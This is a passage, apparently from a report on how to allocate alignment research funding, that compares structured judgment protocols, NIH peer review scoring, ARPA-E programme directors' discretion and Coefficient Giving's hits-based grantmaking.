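The revision concerns a statistical adjustment. Employers turn away weak candidates, so a study of the people they hired covers a narrower range of ability than the applicants had, which makes any selection method look less accurate than it is. Researchers raise the correlations to compensate. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, that earlier researchers had usually worked out the size of this adjustment from studies of applicants and applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had chosen by other means, so most needed little adjustment.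 Sackett and colleagues made no adjustment where they had no sound basis for one, so their figures may be slightly low.

The revision lowered the average score for structured interviews but widened their lead. They now rank first among the selection methods compared, ahead of job knowledge tests and tests of general mental ability. If interview scores and job performance both follow bell curves, an employer choosing between two random candidates would pick the better one about 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one.

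This is good evidence for structure as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of delaying the verdict. Structured interviews also tend to have better questions. Sackett and colleagues note that their top-ranked methods are specific to individual jobs, so the questions may account for much of the gain. The results also vary widely between settings. In the weakest tenth of settings, structured interviews do no better than the average unstructured one.

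### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

Kahneman and two professors who study business decisions, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, adapted the structured interview into the Mediating Assessments Protocol, for choices such as whether to buy a competitor or invest in a start-up. A mediating assessment is a score for one attribute, which people settle on after looking at the evidence and before making the decision. A company considering whether to buy a competitor would follow these steps.

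1. **Choose the assessments.** The team lists a handful of attributes in advance, such as the expected gain in revenue and the quality of the other company's managers. Any attribute that could settle the matter alone comes first. With a new technology, for example, the team would start with whether it works at all.
2. **Make each assessment independently.** Each chapter of the team's report covers one attribute and ends with a rating of how strongly the evidence in that chapter favours the purchase. The rating ignores how important the attribute is and what the other chapters contain.
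3. **Use a reference class.** A reference class is a set of comparable cases. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, tell assessors to take this outside view wherever possible. One venture capital firm keeps a list of the dozens of founders it has encountered, and asks whether a new founder's technical skills match those of the best six or belong in the second quartile.
4. **Show the profile.** The board goes through the attributes one at a time. Members consider each rating alone and then together, and accept or change it. They avoid general comments about the purchase until all the ratings are on display, unless somebody uncovers a fact, such as accounting fraud, that ends the discussion.
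5. **Give the verdict.** Only now do members discuss the purchase as a whole and vote.

No formula combines the ratings. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against explicit weights because executives reject schemes that leave no room for intuition, including intuition about how the criteria interact. This is a reason to expect that executives wouldn't use a formula, but it doesn't show whether a formula would be more accurate.

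The protocol also gives intuition more power than the army did. The army put the closed-eyes rating into a formula, and the interviewer didn't make the decision. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman tells a manager who is hiring a sales representative to score six traits, add up the scores and hire the top scorer. Because the manager has the final say, he recommends skipping the closed-eyes step. The army's results are therefore a good reason to ask experts for a late overall rating, but a weaker reason to let that rating overrule the scores.

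There is very little direct evidence that the protocol improves strategic decisions. In the 2019 article, members of the venture capital firm, which isn't named, said that the new process saved time and cited several investments where they believed it had led to a distinctly better decision. These are the opinions of people who had chosen the procedure, reported by the people who designed it. The article gives no figures on investment returns and acknowledges that quantitative effects "will take years to assess".

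So most of the support for the protocol comes from hiring. The reasoning about halos applies well to acquisitions, since a board member can be as easily swayed by a good first impression as an interviewer. The way of choosing criteria applies less well, because employers can check which questions predict good work, but a company making a rare acquisition can't check which criteria predict a good one.

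### Scoring debate

Suppose the funder with $10 million uses the protocol to assess oversight by debate. It might choose the five assessments below and rate debate on each one compared with the other alignment directions it knows. The ratings are invented.

| Assessment | Reference class | Rating | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would debate still work if the systems were far more capable than the judge? | None | Middle third | Opinion |
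| Would training teach the systems to argue as intended? | Other training methods, comparing what developers wanted with what models learned | Bottom third | Results from current models, extended to future ones |
| Would AI companies use it? | Safety methods that outside researchers proposed | Middle third | A small number of cases |
| Do judges reach better answers after hearing both sides? | Experiments with debate, and adversarial procedures such as trials | Middle third | Questions whose answers the researchers already knew |
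| Could the field spend the money well? | Grants of similar size to other young fields | Top third | Hiring and spending records |

Splitting the question makes comparisons easier to find, because the funder no longer needs a single comparison group for debate as a whole. It can use trials for the question about judges and grant records for the question about spending.

Unfortunately, the best evidence is about the least important questions. The protocol would have the funder start with the make-or-break question in the top row, which has no reference class. Experiments in which a weak judge hears much stronger debaters could serve as a substitute, but someone would still have to guess whether the results hold for systems that don't exist yet. The second row has a similar problem. The funder finds solid records only when it reaches the question of whether the field can hire people.

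The profile is still useful because it shows that the main worry is training, which a sum of the five ratings would hide. In the final discussion, the panel can act on that worry, for instance by funding debate only together with some theory. Anyone who disagrees can see which rating to dispute.

### Cost, false precision and unusual ideas

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony say the protocol adds little work, but they have in mind companies that already write long reports before a purchase. A funder starting from nothing would need 30 hours per direction for five assessments, if two raters each spent three hours on every assessment. Three directions would take 90 hours, which is little time for a $10 million decision. For the more than 800 applications that UK AISI received, the same procedure would take at least 24,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. The full protocol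 therefore suits directions and shortlisted proposals better than a first round of applications.

Keeping the ratings independent may be harder than finding time for them. Few people understand debate well enough to judge whether training would work, and many of them probably work on it or on a competing approach. If the same three researchers have to rate every row, the halo effect can return.

A table of ratings can also look more informative than it is. Kahneman suggested to Duke that investors should rate how promising an investment is from one to seven instead of estimating its chance of success, because people find it much easier to rate a quality than to judge a probability. He said that people could answer if asked how tall a New York building would have to be to match a certain man's intelligence. If people can answer that question, an expert's willingness to rate how promising debate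 is against superhuman systems is no sign that the expert knows anything about it. Relative ratings will also put some direction in the top third even if none of them works. The funder could deal with part of the problem by letting raters leave a row blank and by showing the basis for each rating next to the number.

The psychologist Gary Klein, who has studied how firefighters make decisions under pressure, doubts that people should always save intuition for last. In *When to Consult Your Intuition*, he agrees with Kahneman that an early verdict biases the separate scores, but argues that scoring can also distort intuition. Someone who has spent a day breaking a choice into parts may no longer recover their first impression. Klein also warns that improvised criteria may overlap, miss important aspects of the choice, or keep people from noticing anything the list leaves out.

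That warning matters most for a new idea. Suppose a researcher proposes a way to make dangerous behaviour impossible by design, so that nobody would need to supervise the system. The proposal would score badly or not at all on the table for debate, because two of the table's five rows are about judges and debaters. More general criteria would fit the proposal better, but they would reveal less about debate.

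Klein lists conditions that favour each order, and alignment funding meets some of both. Scoring first is favoured because funders have time to analyse, they must justify their choices to others, and their experts have had little practice at judging whole directions. But the goals are unclear, the criteria are untested and the field changes fast, which Klein treats as reasons not to rely heavily on an early analysis. It also matters whether the funder can change course. Klein compares some decisions to felling a tree, which nobody can undo halfway, and others to trimming a hedge. A five-year commitment to debate is closer to felling a tree, while a one-year grant leaves room to adjust.

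A funder with enough experts could get some of the benefit of both orders by dividing the work. One researcher would read the proposal and privately write down a first impression, including anything that seemed unusual. Other researchers would score the proposal on each criterion without seeing that note, and the panel would read the note only after seeing all the scores.

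## Peer review scores at the US National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, uses a form of structured judgment to evaluate tens of thousands of proposals a year. Unlike the firms using the Mediating Assessments Protocol, NIH has a long record of how the projects it funded turned out. Researchers have compared the scores of more than 100,000 grants with the papers that resulted.

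### From criterion scores to an award

At least three reviewers read each application and write critiques. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, which took effect for most research project grants in January 2025, asks them to score two criteria from 1 (best) to 9: the importance of the research, including its novelty, and its rigour and feasibility. Reviewers also judge whether expertise and resources are sufficient, but don't score them. Before 2025, they scored five criteria, including the investigator and the institution. NIH dropped those two scores to reduce the influence of reputation.

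Each reviewer also gives a preliminary overall impact score for how likely the project is to have a lasting and powerful influence on its field. No formula connects this score to the others. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide for applicants from NIAID, NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, says reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit. Important work that isn't innovative can still get an exceptional score.

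The panel, which NIH calls a study section, normally discusses the better half of its applications. After the discussion, every member, including those who wrote no critique, privately gives a score from 1 to 9. NIH averages the scores, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten. If five members of a 20-person panel vote 2, ten vote 3 and five vote 4, the average is 3.0 and the overall impact score is 30.

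For its standard research grant, the R01, NIH then converts the score to a percentile, where lower is better. The percentile ranks an application against those the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings, according to *Scoring and Summary Statements* from NINDS, the neurology institute. If the application with a score of 30 ranks 24th out of 200, it is at the 12th percentile. A panel therefore can't win more grants for its field by scoring every application leniently.

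Until recently, about half of NIH's institutes set a payline, a percentile up to which they funded nearly every application. NIAID (2018) set its payline for established R01 applicants at the 14th percentile for the 2019 fiscal year, so an application at the 12th percentile would normally have won a grant. Each reviewer scored applications holistically, but NIH combined the scores mechanically, and at these institutes the payline determined most funding decisions.

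Scoring the criteria first probably protects less against the halo effect at NIH than it did in the Israeli army, because NIH reviewers submit their criterion scores and preliminary verdict together, after reading the whole application. DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous scientist who reviews for NIH, says in the post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* that nearly all reviewers shade their scores towards the "fund" or "don't fund" message they want to send. This is one reviewer's impression, but it is the problem Kahneman described to Duke.

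### More discretion since 2025

NIH (2025) announced that from January 2026 its institutes would no longer rely on paylines. Institute directors, who have always made the final funding decisions, now weigh the reviews together with NIH's mission, the balance of topics, applicants' career stage, geography and the money available. Thirteen directors explained the change in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026). Several expected little difference because their institutes had never followed a payline. Institutes will document internally why they fund each successful application, but the directors did not promise a similar record for applications that score well and are not funded.

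NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes reducing the role of scores much further. Panels would vote as they do now, but everyone involved in the funding decision, including NIH programme staff and institute directors, would see one of three labels instead of the resulting score and percentile. NIH took comments until 13 October 2026.

| | Until 2025 | Since January 2026 | Proposed in August 2026 |
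|---|---|---|---|
| Result that officials see | Score and percentile | Score and percentile | "Most competitive" (top 25%), "competitive" (next 25%) or "not discussed" |
| Payline | At about half the institutes | None | None |
| Final decision | Institute director | Institute director | Institute director |

Officials would still get the written critiques and criterion scores, but applications at the 1st and 24th percentiles would carry the same label.

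NIH argues that the scores are imprecise and that averaging them loses information. Jon Lorsch, a deputy director, gave an example in a webinar that NIH (2026) transcribed. Three reviewers might each give one application a 3, and give another 1, 3 and 6. After discussion, both could end up with a final score of 30, although the second had divided the reviewers. Lorsch is right that the average hides this disagreement, but NIH could fix that by reporting the spread next to it. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that the proposal would make peer review more of "an eligibility screen" and make it harder to tell when officials had departed from a panel's judgment.

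Officials now have less information from peer review when they decide what to fund. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications in one round and more than 35,000 in a later one. To handle the volume, most panels discuss only 30–35% of their applications, and officials may also fund the middle third, which no panel has discussed. The summaries officials receive no longer include a narrative of the discussion, even though NIH wants its staff to look beyond the score. According to DrugMonkey, the share of applications funded fell from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, and the percentile at which funding is nearly certain moved from about the 9th to the 4th.

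Even if the scores are as imprecise as NIH believes, officials' choices may not be better, and NIH's documents don't compare the two.

### How far reviewers agree

NIH doesn't give researchers access to its review records, so Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) ran their own reviews. They had 43 reviewers follow NIH's procedure on the same group of 25 real applications. The reviewers didn't agree about quality, either in their scores or in the strengths and weaknesses they described. The team's university, UW–Madison, said that once the weaker proposals were gone, the scores couldn't distinguish among the rest.

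This was a hard test because all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so there were no terrible proposals that reviewers could easily have agreed about. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* shows the same pattern in another set of applications. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. But the lack of bad proposals probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Agreement was still low in a later experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 applications, half of which NIH had turned down.

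Review scores are somewhat more reliable at other agencies. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites reliabilities of 0.18 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund. By the square-root rule, even scores with a reliability of 0.18 could correlate with later results at up to 0.42.

It is hard to say what would raise agreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined possible explanations, including reviewers' experience and expertise, in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Most of the effects it found were small.

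Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement in the staged reviews on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels reviewing the same applications. An applicant's chances would therefore have depended on which panel reviewed the application. A funder that convenes only one panel of alignment researchers would see its members agree but couldn't tell whether another panel would reach the same view.

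### Whether scores predict papers and citations

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied 137,215 R01 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that credited each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and related patents. A peer review score about ten percentile points worse (one standard deviation in their data) was associated with about 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents.

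Those figures adjust for field, year, institution and the applicant's earlier publications and grants. The adjustment matters because past publications alone can predict citations to some extent. The adjusted figures roughly measure what reviewers learned by reading the application.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) kept only the 102,740 grants from the same data that scored at the 20th percentile or better, because funding cutoffs seldom go beyond that. Within this group, the percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better percentile only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

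One paper reads as a defence of peer review and the other as an indictment, but the numbers are close. Li and Agha's grants averaged 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Before they allowed for applicants' records, a percentile one standard deviation worse went with 18.6% fewer citations, or about 54. As a correlation, that is roughly

54 ÷ 574 ≈ 0.09

The exact share of variation explained in Fang and colleagues' straight-line analysis was 0.78%, which also gives a correlation of about 0.09 (√0.0078). An agency making thousands of grants may reasonably care about a 15% difference in average citations, but an applicant who misses the payline by two points may also reasonably call the decision arbitrary.

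Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better clearly earned more citations than the rest, while citations differed very little by score between the 3rd and 20th percentiles. Li and Agha similarly found the steepest relationship between scores and outcomes among the best-scored grants. It looks as if panels can recognise a few outstanding applications but struggle to rank the merely good ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* offers a less flattering explanation, the Matthew effect, in which eminent scientists attract credit because they are eminent and so would get both the best scores and the most citations. Li and Agha's adjustments for past success should remove some of this effect, though probably not all.

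### The applications nobody funded

Both analyses include only funded grants, so their correlations are lower than they would be across all applications. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it also affects studies of people whom employers had already hired. Suppose scores correlate 0.3 with later results across all applications, and both follow bell curves. If NIH funds only the top-scoring fifth, the correlation among funded grants will be about 0.15. By the same calculation, Fang and colleagues' 0.09 would correspond to about 0.19 across all applications.

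Nobody can verify that larger figure, because it assumes that scores and results are related in the same way among rejected applications, and projects that never start produce no papers to count.

The restriction affects the two papers differently. Li and Agha kept the grants that scored worse than the 20th percentile, about a quarter of their total, which gave them a wider range of scores to compare. Fang and colleagues removed these grants, which by itself tends to lower the correlation. Many of the grants probably date from earlier years, since Fang and colleagues note that paylines used to be more generous. Others were funded as exceptions to the payline. Fang and colleagues cite a government audit that found exceptions made up 13% of R01 awards in 2003–2007. Officials may have picked them for merits that the panel missed, which would make the scores look less accurate than they are.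 But exceptions also tended to start late in the year on reduced budgets, which would make the scores look more accurate.

Restriction of range is not a defence of using the scores to choose between applications near the funding line. A funder making that choice needs to know whether an application at the 8th percentile will do better than one at the 14th, and a narrow range of scores is the right place to look for that. Restriction of range matters for the broader question of whether reviewers can tell good science from bad.

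Stimulus money once allowed NIH's drug abuse institute to fund applications that scored just outside its usual cut-off. Its director, Nora Volkow, said in NIH's webinar that these grants later did no differently from grants within the cut-off. But the two groups had nearly the same scores, so this could have happened even if the scores were fairly accurate.

### Novel proposals and harsh scores

Volkow also said that researchers complain that panels are too conservative, and two experiments support this complaint. In one, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own speciality, where they presumably knew more of the problems.

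Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2022) showed 369 reviewers scores that supposedly came from other reviewers, then let them revise their own. Those who saw more critical scores lowered theirs by more than those who saw favourable scores raised theirs. The same could happen at NIH, where panel members can see the assigned reviewers' scores before they vote, so a critical reviewer may influence the panel more than an enthusiastic one.

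Averaging scores adds to the penalty. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so a funder that ranks by the average will tend to pass them over. In Lorsch's example, an agency looking for breakthroughs may want the application with scores of 1, 3 and 6.

Neither experiment followed the projects to their results, so reviewers may have marked novel proposals down because more of them would have failed. Li and Agha's data also count against a strong bias. A percentile score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%, a larger drop than for citations in general, so panels had some ability to spot the biggest successes. But the data cover only funded grants, so they don't include any brilliant proposals that panels rejected.

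Alignment funders would face this risk with the earlier example of a method that would make dangerous behaviour impossible by design. Reviewers who have spent years researching debate could quickly list the method's weaknesses, and few people would know enough to answer them.

### Writing for the reviewers

NIH publishes its criteria, so applicants tailor their proposals to them. NIAID warns that clarity and presentation "can make or break your application". Volkow said that new investigators often score worse because they are still learning how to write proposals. To that extent, the score measures a skill that has little to do with the research. Li and Agha adjusted for applicants' earlier NIH grants, partly to account for this skill, and the link between scores and citations hardly changed. This check is imperfect because people who win grants may also be better scientists.

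Review criteria can influence which projects scientists propose as well as how they word their proposals. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) models scientists who choose questions knowing that a panel will review their plan and a journal will review their results. A scientist who expects the panel to reward feasibility may drop a risky question before writing a proposal, and experiments on submitted proposals can't detect that loss.

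A criterion also separates applicants less well once they all know how to satisfy it. UK AISI tells applicants that it wants actionable work, so a team trying to prove theoretical guarantees could, without changing its research, add a paragraph about how AI companies might use a theorem.

Moving the decision to officials doesn't end this. DrugMonkey asks, with some bitterness, whether reviewers should now praise "gold standard science" and an institution's location to get good applications past NIH's staff. Reviewers used to express their opinion of an application through its percentile. If officials stop relying on the percentile, reviewers have a reason to write for the officials and have to guess what each one wants.

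### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers screen out the weak applications and the funder draws at random among those that scores can't separate. If 100 people apply, 20 pass the screen and there is money for ten, each of the 20 has a 50% chance of funding. Fang and Casadevall argue for this in *Research Funding*. With Bowen, they suggest that NIH reviewers identify the top 20% of applications and that the agency then choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities. NIH's recent changes are much closer to choosing by agency priorities.

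Fang and colleagues mention that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, but they report no results from it. They argue from how little the scores predict, which isn't evidence that a lottery funds better science. A lottery can't beat a score that carries even a little information. With a correlation of 0.09, and again assuming bell curves, the higher-ranked of two applications is the better one about 53% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. A funder that already has detailed scores loses slightly by ignoring them. Any gain from a lottery has to come from saving reviewers' time, if they can stop at a rough sort, and from giving unpopular ideas that pass the screen the same chance as fashionable ones.

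A lottery also provides evidence that is lost under a payline. Because winners come from the whole pool of 20, the funder can score all 20 applications, set the scores aside and check later whether they predicted anything within that pool. Comparing winners with losers would show what the money itself achieved. A lottery would suit UK AISI's 800 applications much better than a choice among three research directions.

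### Papers as an outcome measure

These arguments about validity all depend on counting papers and citations, which are a poor measure of what NIH wants. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, said in the webinar that success means better health and can't be judged by papers alone. Li and Agha would have preferred to link grants to health and survival but found that too difficult. Citations also come from the same community as the reviewers, so if reviewers and citing researchers followed the same fashion, the scores would look accurate.

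Alignment funders can count papers too, but the count would have the same faults. A technique for reading a model's internal activity could collect thousands of citations and never help anyone catch a dangerous system. Still, citation counts could show whether reviewers can predict which projects other researchers will build on.

Most alignment funders would need far more grants to learn even that. A funder needs results from roughly 970 grants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.09. With the 60 projects it selected, UK AISI would be likely to detect only a correlation of about 0.35 or more. Those 60 also came from the top 7% or so of applications, a narrower range than Fang and colleagues examined, and this restriction of range would shrink any correlation.

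## Grant officers who decide on their own judgment: ARPA-E and Coefficient Giving

A funder that finds review panels too conservative can collect reviewers' scores but let one well-informed person choose. ARPA-E, the US government's energy research agency, has worked this way since 2009. Coefficient Giving, which supplies more than half the grant money in AI safety, gives its staff similar freedom. The evidence from ARPA-E is better because the agency kept the scores, so researchers could see how often its officers departed from them and how those projects fared.

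### How ARPA-E chooses

Congress modelled ARPA-E on the defence agency DARPA and told it to pursue energy technologies that industry finds too uncertain. The agency hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. They have no long career there to protect, so they have little reason to avoid risky projects.

Each director designs a programme around a technical target and invites proposals. The target for BEEST, an early programme, was a car battery costing no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical one cost $800 to $1,200. About three outside experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, its technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. The most common weights are 30% for each of the first three and 10% for the last.

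That is a complete scoring rubric, but the programme director can ignore the total. The director reads the proposal, the reviews and the applicant's reply, then recommends projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) says that the choice depends on how much each project could help the agency's goals if it succeeded, and doesn't strictly follow the reviewers' ranking. It also says that the agency's founding law explicitly gives directors this discretion.

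Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared the directors' choices with a selection based only on review scores. They had reviews of 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%, and they interviewed nine current and former staff. For each programme, they calculated the cut-off score that would have selected the same number of proposals as the directors did. BEEST, for example, funded 9 of 74 proposals, so its cut-off was the ninth-highest average score.

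Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% had scored below the cut-off. If directors had ignored the scores, the figure would have been closer to 69%, the share of all proposals that the agency turned down. An extra point of average score raised the chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if the agency had simply ranked proposals by score. ARPA-E's directors overruled the scores for about half of their projects, whereas Grove and Meehl would let an expert overrule a formula only for an unusually strong reason, such as a broken leg.

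They favoured proposals that divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 2, 3 and 4 was about 14 percentage points more likely to win funding than one with scores of 3, 3 and 3, although both average 3. One enthusiastic reviewer seems to have made the difference, because the lowest score had no detectable effect once the researchers controlled for the highest. When they excluded proposals with fewer than three reviews, the result for disagreement weakened but the preference for a high top score grew stronger.

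Directors also tended to pick proposals that reviewers called "creative", even over others with the same average score. This could be due to chance, since the researchers tested 15 words. If none of the words mattered, there would still be about a 14% probability of at least one result this strong.

Some directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments. They might discount a reviewer who was always harsh or who was writing outside their own field. They also wanted each programme to try several approaches, so BEEST funded new anode materials, new manufacturing methods and batteries without lithium. Reviewers can't judge that balance when each sees only about six proposals, and a rubric that scores proposals one at a time can't capture it. The same problem came up earlier with debate and learning theory, where each grant might be worth more alongside the other. ARPA-E's directors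 had the authority to act on such connections.

### Whether the directors chose well

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that projects below the cut-off did about as well as the rest on early measures. The differences in the table allow for programme, organisation type and award size. The last column gives rough 95% ranges based on the study's standard errors.

| Early result | Share of all projects | Difference for low-scoring projects | Plausible range |
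|---|---|---|---|
| At least one paper | 45% | −6 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 points | −20 to +25 |
| Private funding, a product or other market activity | 32% | +3 points | −14 to +20 |
| Any of these | 75% | +4 points | −10 to +18 |

These ranges are too wide to show that the projects performed equally well. Low-scoring projects might have been anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to 25 points more likely to produce a patent application. Projects that would have missed the cut-off if the agency had ranked proposals by their lowest score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. This may be chance, since it is one of 15 comparisons, but it may also mean that some of the critics whom directors disregarded were right.

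Even a precise finding of equal results would be hard to interpret. A director might accept high-scoring proposals readily but take a low-scoring one only after spotting something special in it. If the director's judgment is good, the two groups could do equally well even though the scores are informative. They would also do equally well if neither the scores nor the director's judgment predicted success. The directors then managed the projects they chose and may have given their favourites extra help.

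The study has no results for the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected, so it can't compare discretion with ranking by score. To make that comparison, ARPA-E would have to fund a random sample of those proposals and track them alongside the projects directors chose. It should preferably do so for decades, because it wants to transform the energy system and papers are only an early sign of progress. The study is good evidence that officers with discretion will use it to fund disputed ideas, but much weaker evidence that they pick the right ones. The paper discloses that Kearney works for a venture firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

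A funder could use a formula to copy part of what the directors did. It could rank proposals by their highest score, or give each reviewer a "golden ticket" that gets one proposal funded whatever the others think. IFP, a US think tank, wants agencies to test golden tickets. Researchers may welcome such changes. In a study by Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, biomedical scientists choosing between hypothetical projects preferred those on which reviewers disagreed. If the problem with panels is that averaging scores puts unusual ideas at a disadvantage, a funder can change the formula without giving anyone discretion.

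### Hits-based giving

Supporters of discretion have a broader argument, based on how unevenly good results are spread. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's former name), called its approach hits-based giving. The idea comes from businesses such as venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. Karnofsky compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one of the same size that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder that cares about the average should value them equally, even though the second will probably fail.

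Karnofsky thought philanthropy had often worked this way. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that helped start the Green Revolution. Katharine McCormick funded crucial early work on the contraceptive pill when the subject was too controversial for governments and most other donors.

If a few grants produce most of the value, many sensible rules risk excluding them. A funder that insists on strong evidence will mostly back ideas that others have already explored, and one that waits for experts to agree will miss ideas whose value most experts haven't yet seen. Karnofsky also wanted few people involved in each decision, because compromises among many people tend to be reasonable but are seldom extraordinary. Ideally, the person who knows the field best would seek advice and then decide, without having to convince outsiders in writing. Karnofsky still used importance,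 tractability and neglectedness as criteria, and thought it a bad sign if no expert supported an idea.

Short rating scales add to the problem. Suppose one research direction has a 50% chance of doing 10 units of good, and another has a 2% chance of doing 1,000. The second is worth four times as much on average, 20 units against 5. On scales from 1 to 5, the first might score 3 for importance and 4 for tractability, and the second 5 and 1. Multiplying the scores gives 12 for the first and 5 for the second, which reverses the order because a five-point scale can't represent a hundredfold difference. The funder could fix this by multiplying actual estimates, but the ranking would then depend on the 2% estimate. At 0.5% the two directions would be equal, and few people could tell which figure is more accurate.

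All this counts against some rules, but it doesn't show that an expert can find the hits. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and can afford 100 of them. Ten are hits worth 100 units each, and the rest are worth 1 unit each.

| Method of choosing | Expected hits | Expected total value | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel that picks hits half as often as a lottery would | 0.5 | 150 | 40% |
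| Lottery | 1 | 199 | 65% |
| Officer who picks hits twice as often as a lottery would | 2 | 298 | 89% |

In this example, the officer is worth twice as much as the panel only because we assume the officer can recognise hits. An officer who favoured the wrong projects would do as badly as the panel. When returns are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme successes dominate them, the officer's judgment matters more, whether it is good or bad.

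They also make skill hard to verify. In this example, a lottery finds at least one hit about two times in three, so one famous success is weak evidence of the funder's skill. It would take about nine rounds, or 900 grants, to have an 80% chance of telling the officer from a lottery, assuming everyone recognises a hit afterwards.

Karnofsky acknowledged that hits are probably hard to predict and that it is hard to know what behaviour leads to them. His historical cases don't show what does, because he chose them for having succeeded. Other donors may have backed strange ideas with equal conviction and got nothing. Review panels can also identify hits to some extent, since NIH scores had some ability to identify the most-cited work. *How many hits does hits based giving get* proposed a study of Open Philanthropy's results, and a later assessment reviewed its 2018 grants.

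The idea that alignment research has heavy-tailed returns is also a guess. One method that reliably aligned very capable systems could matter more than everything else the field produces. But if safety comes from many modest safeguards that each catch some failures, returns will be more even, and a funder would lose less by favouring steady, well-supported work.

### How Coefficient Giving chooses

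Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, wrote that the organisation's grant decisions "rely crucially on our uncertain, subjective judgments". Staff still gather information in a structured way. MATS describes write-ups on the importance, neglectedness and tractability of projects that staff might try to create. A grantmaker then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation.

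In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas, which staff chose in consultation with technical advisers. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. Those who advanced then submitted a research plan and a budget. A short video call was usually enough for a small grant, while larger grants needed more discussion. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

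Open Philanthropy put stars on eight favourite areas, such as experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training, and daggers on three areas where the bar would be high. In effect, staff gave every research direction one of three grades by holistic judgment. Practical uses of interpretability got a star, and debate came under a starred area on testing ways to control AI systems. Theoretical work on why models generalise well or badly got neither mark. Open Philanthropy said the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and didn't claim to have identified the most important ones.

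One of the daggers went to "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", which is odd for a funder of hits. There may be good reasons for this, since most moonshots probably fail and it's hard to judge a new agenda from 300 words. But it shows that officers with discretion won't automatically favour unusual ideas. Like a panel, they may prefer work that is easy to evaluate.

Coefficient Giving has since begun committing more money and deciding faster. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and slightly more than $351 million in August 2026 alone. In 2016, Karnofsky and the philanthropist Cari Tuna both had to approve each grant, but a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving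 approved $10 million for him to set up an institute.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant took six weeks. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding for a new alignment research organisation, plus $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI, leads the organisation. The grant is four times the planned budget of the 21-area call.

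Resolution plans a portfolio of research areas and will also pass some of the money on to other groups. Its researchers will therefore make many of the choices between directions that the funder would otherwise make with a rubric. Karnofsky recommended this approach in 2016, arguing that funders should back strong leaders with few conditions because those leaders understand their work best. NIH, by contrast, has stopped scoring investigators. A funder that selects people needs to know whether past success in research predicts good choices of direction, since even a distinguished researcher may have had little practice making them.

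The conditions on the $52 million give Coefficient Giving some protection, but they concern how fast Resolution grows and how much computing it needs, so Resolution could meet them even if its research produced nothing useful.

### Founding projects to fill gaps

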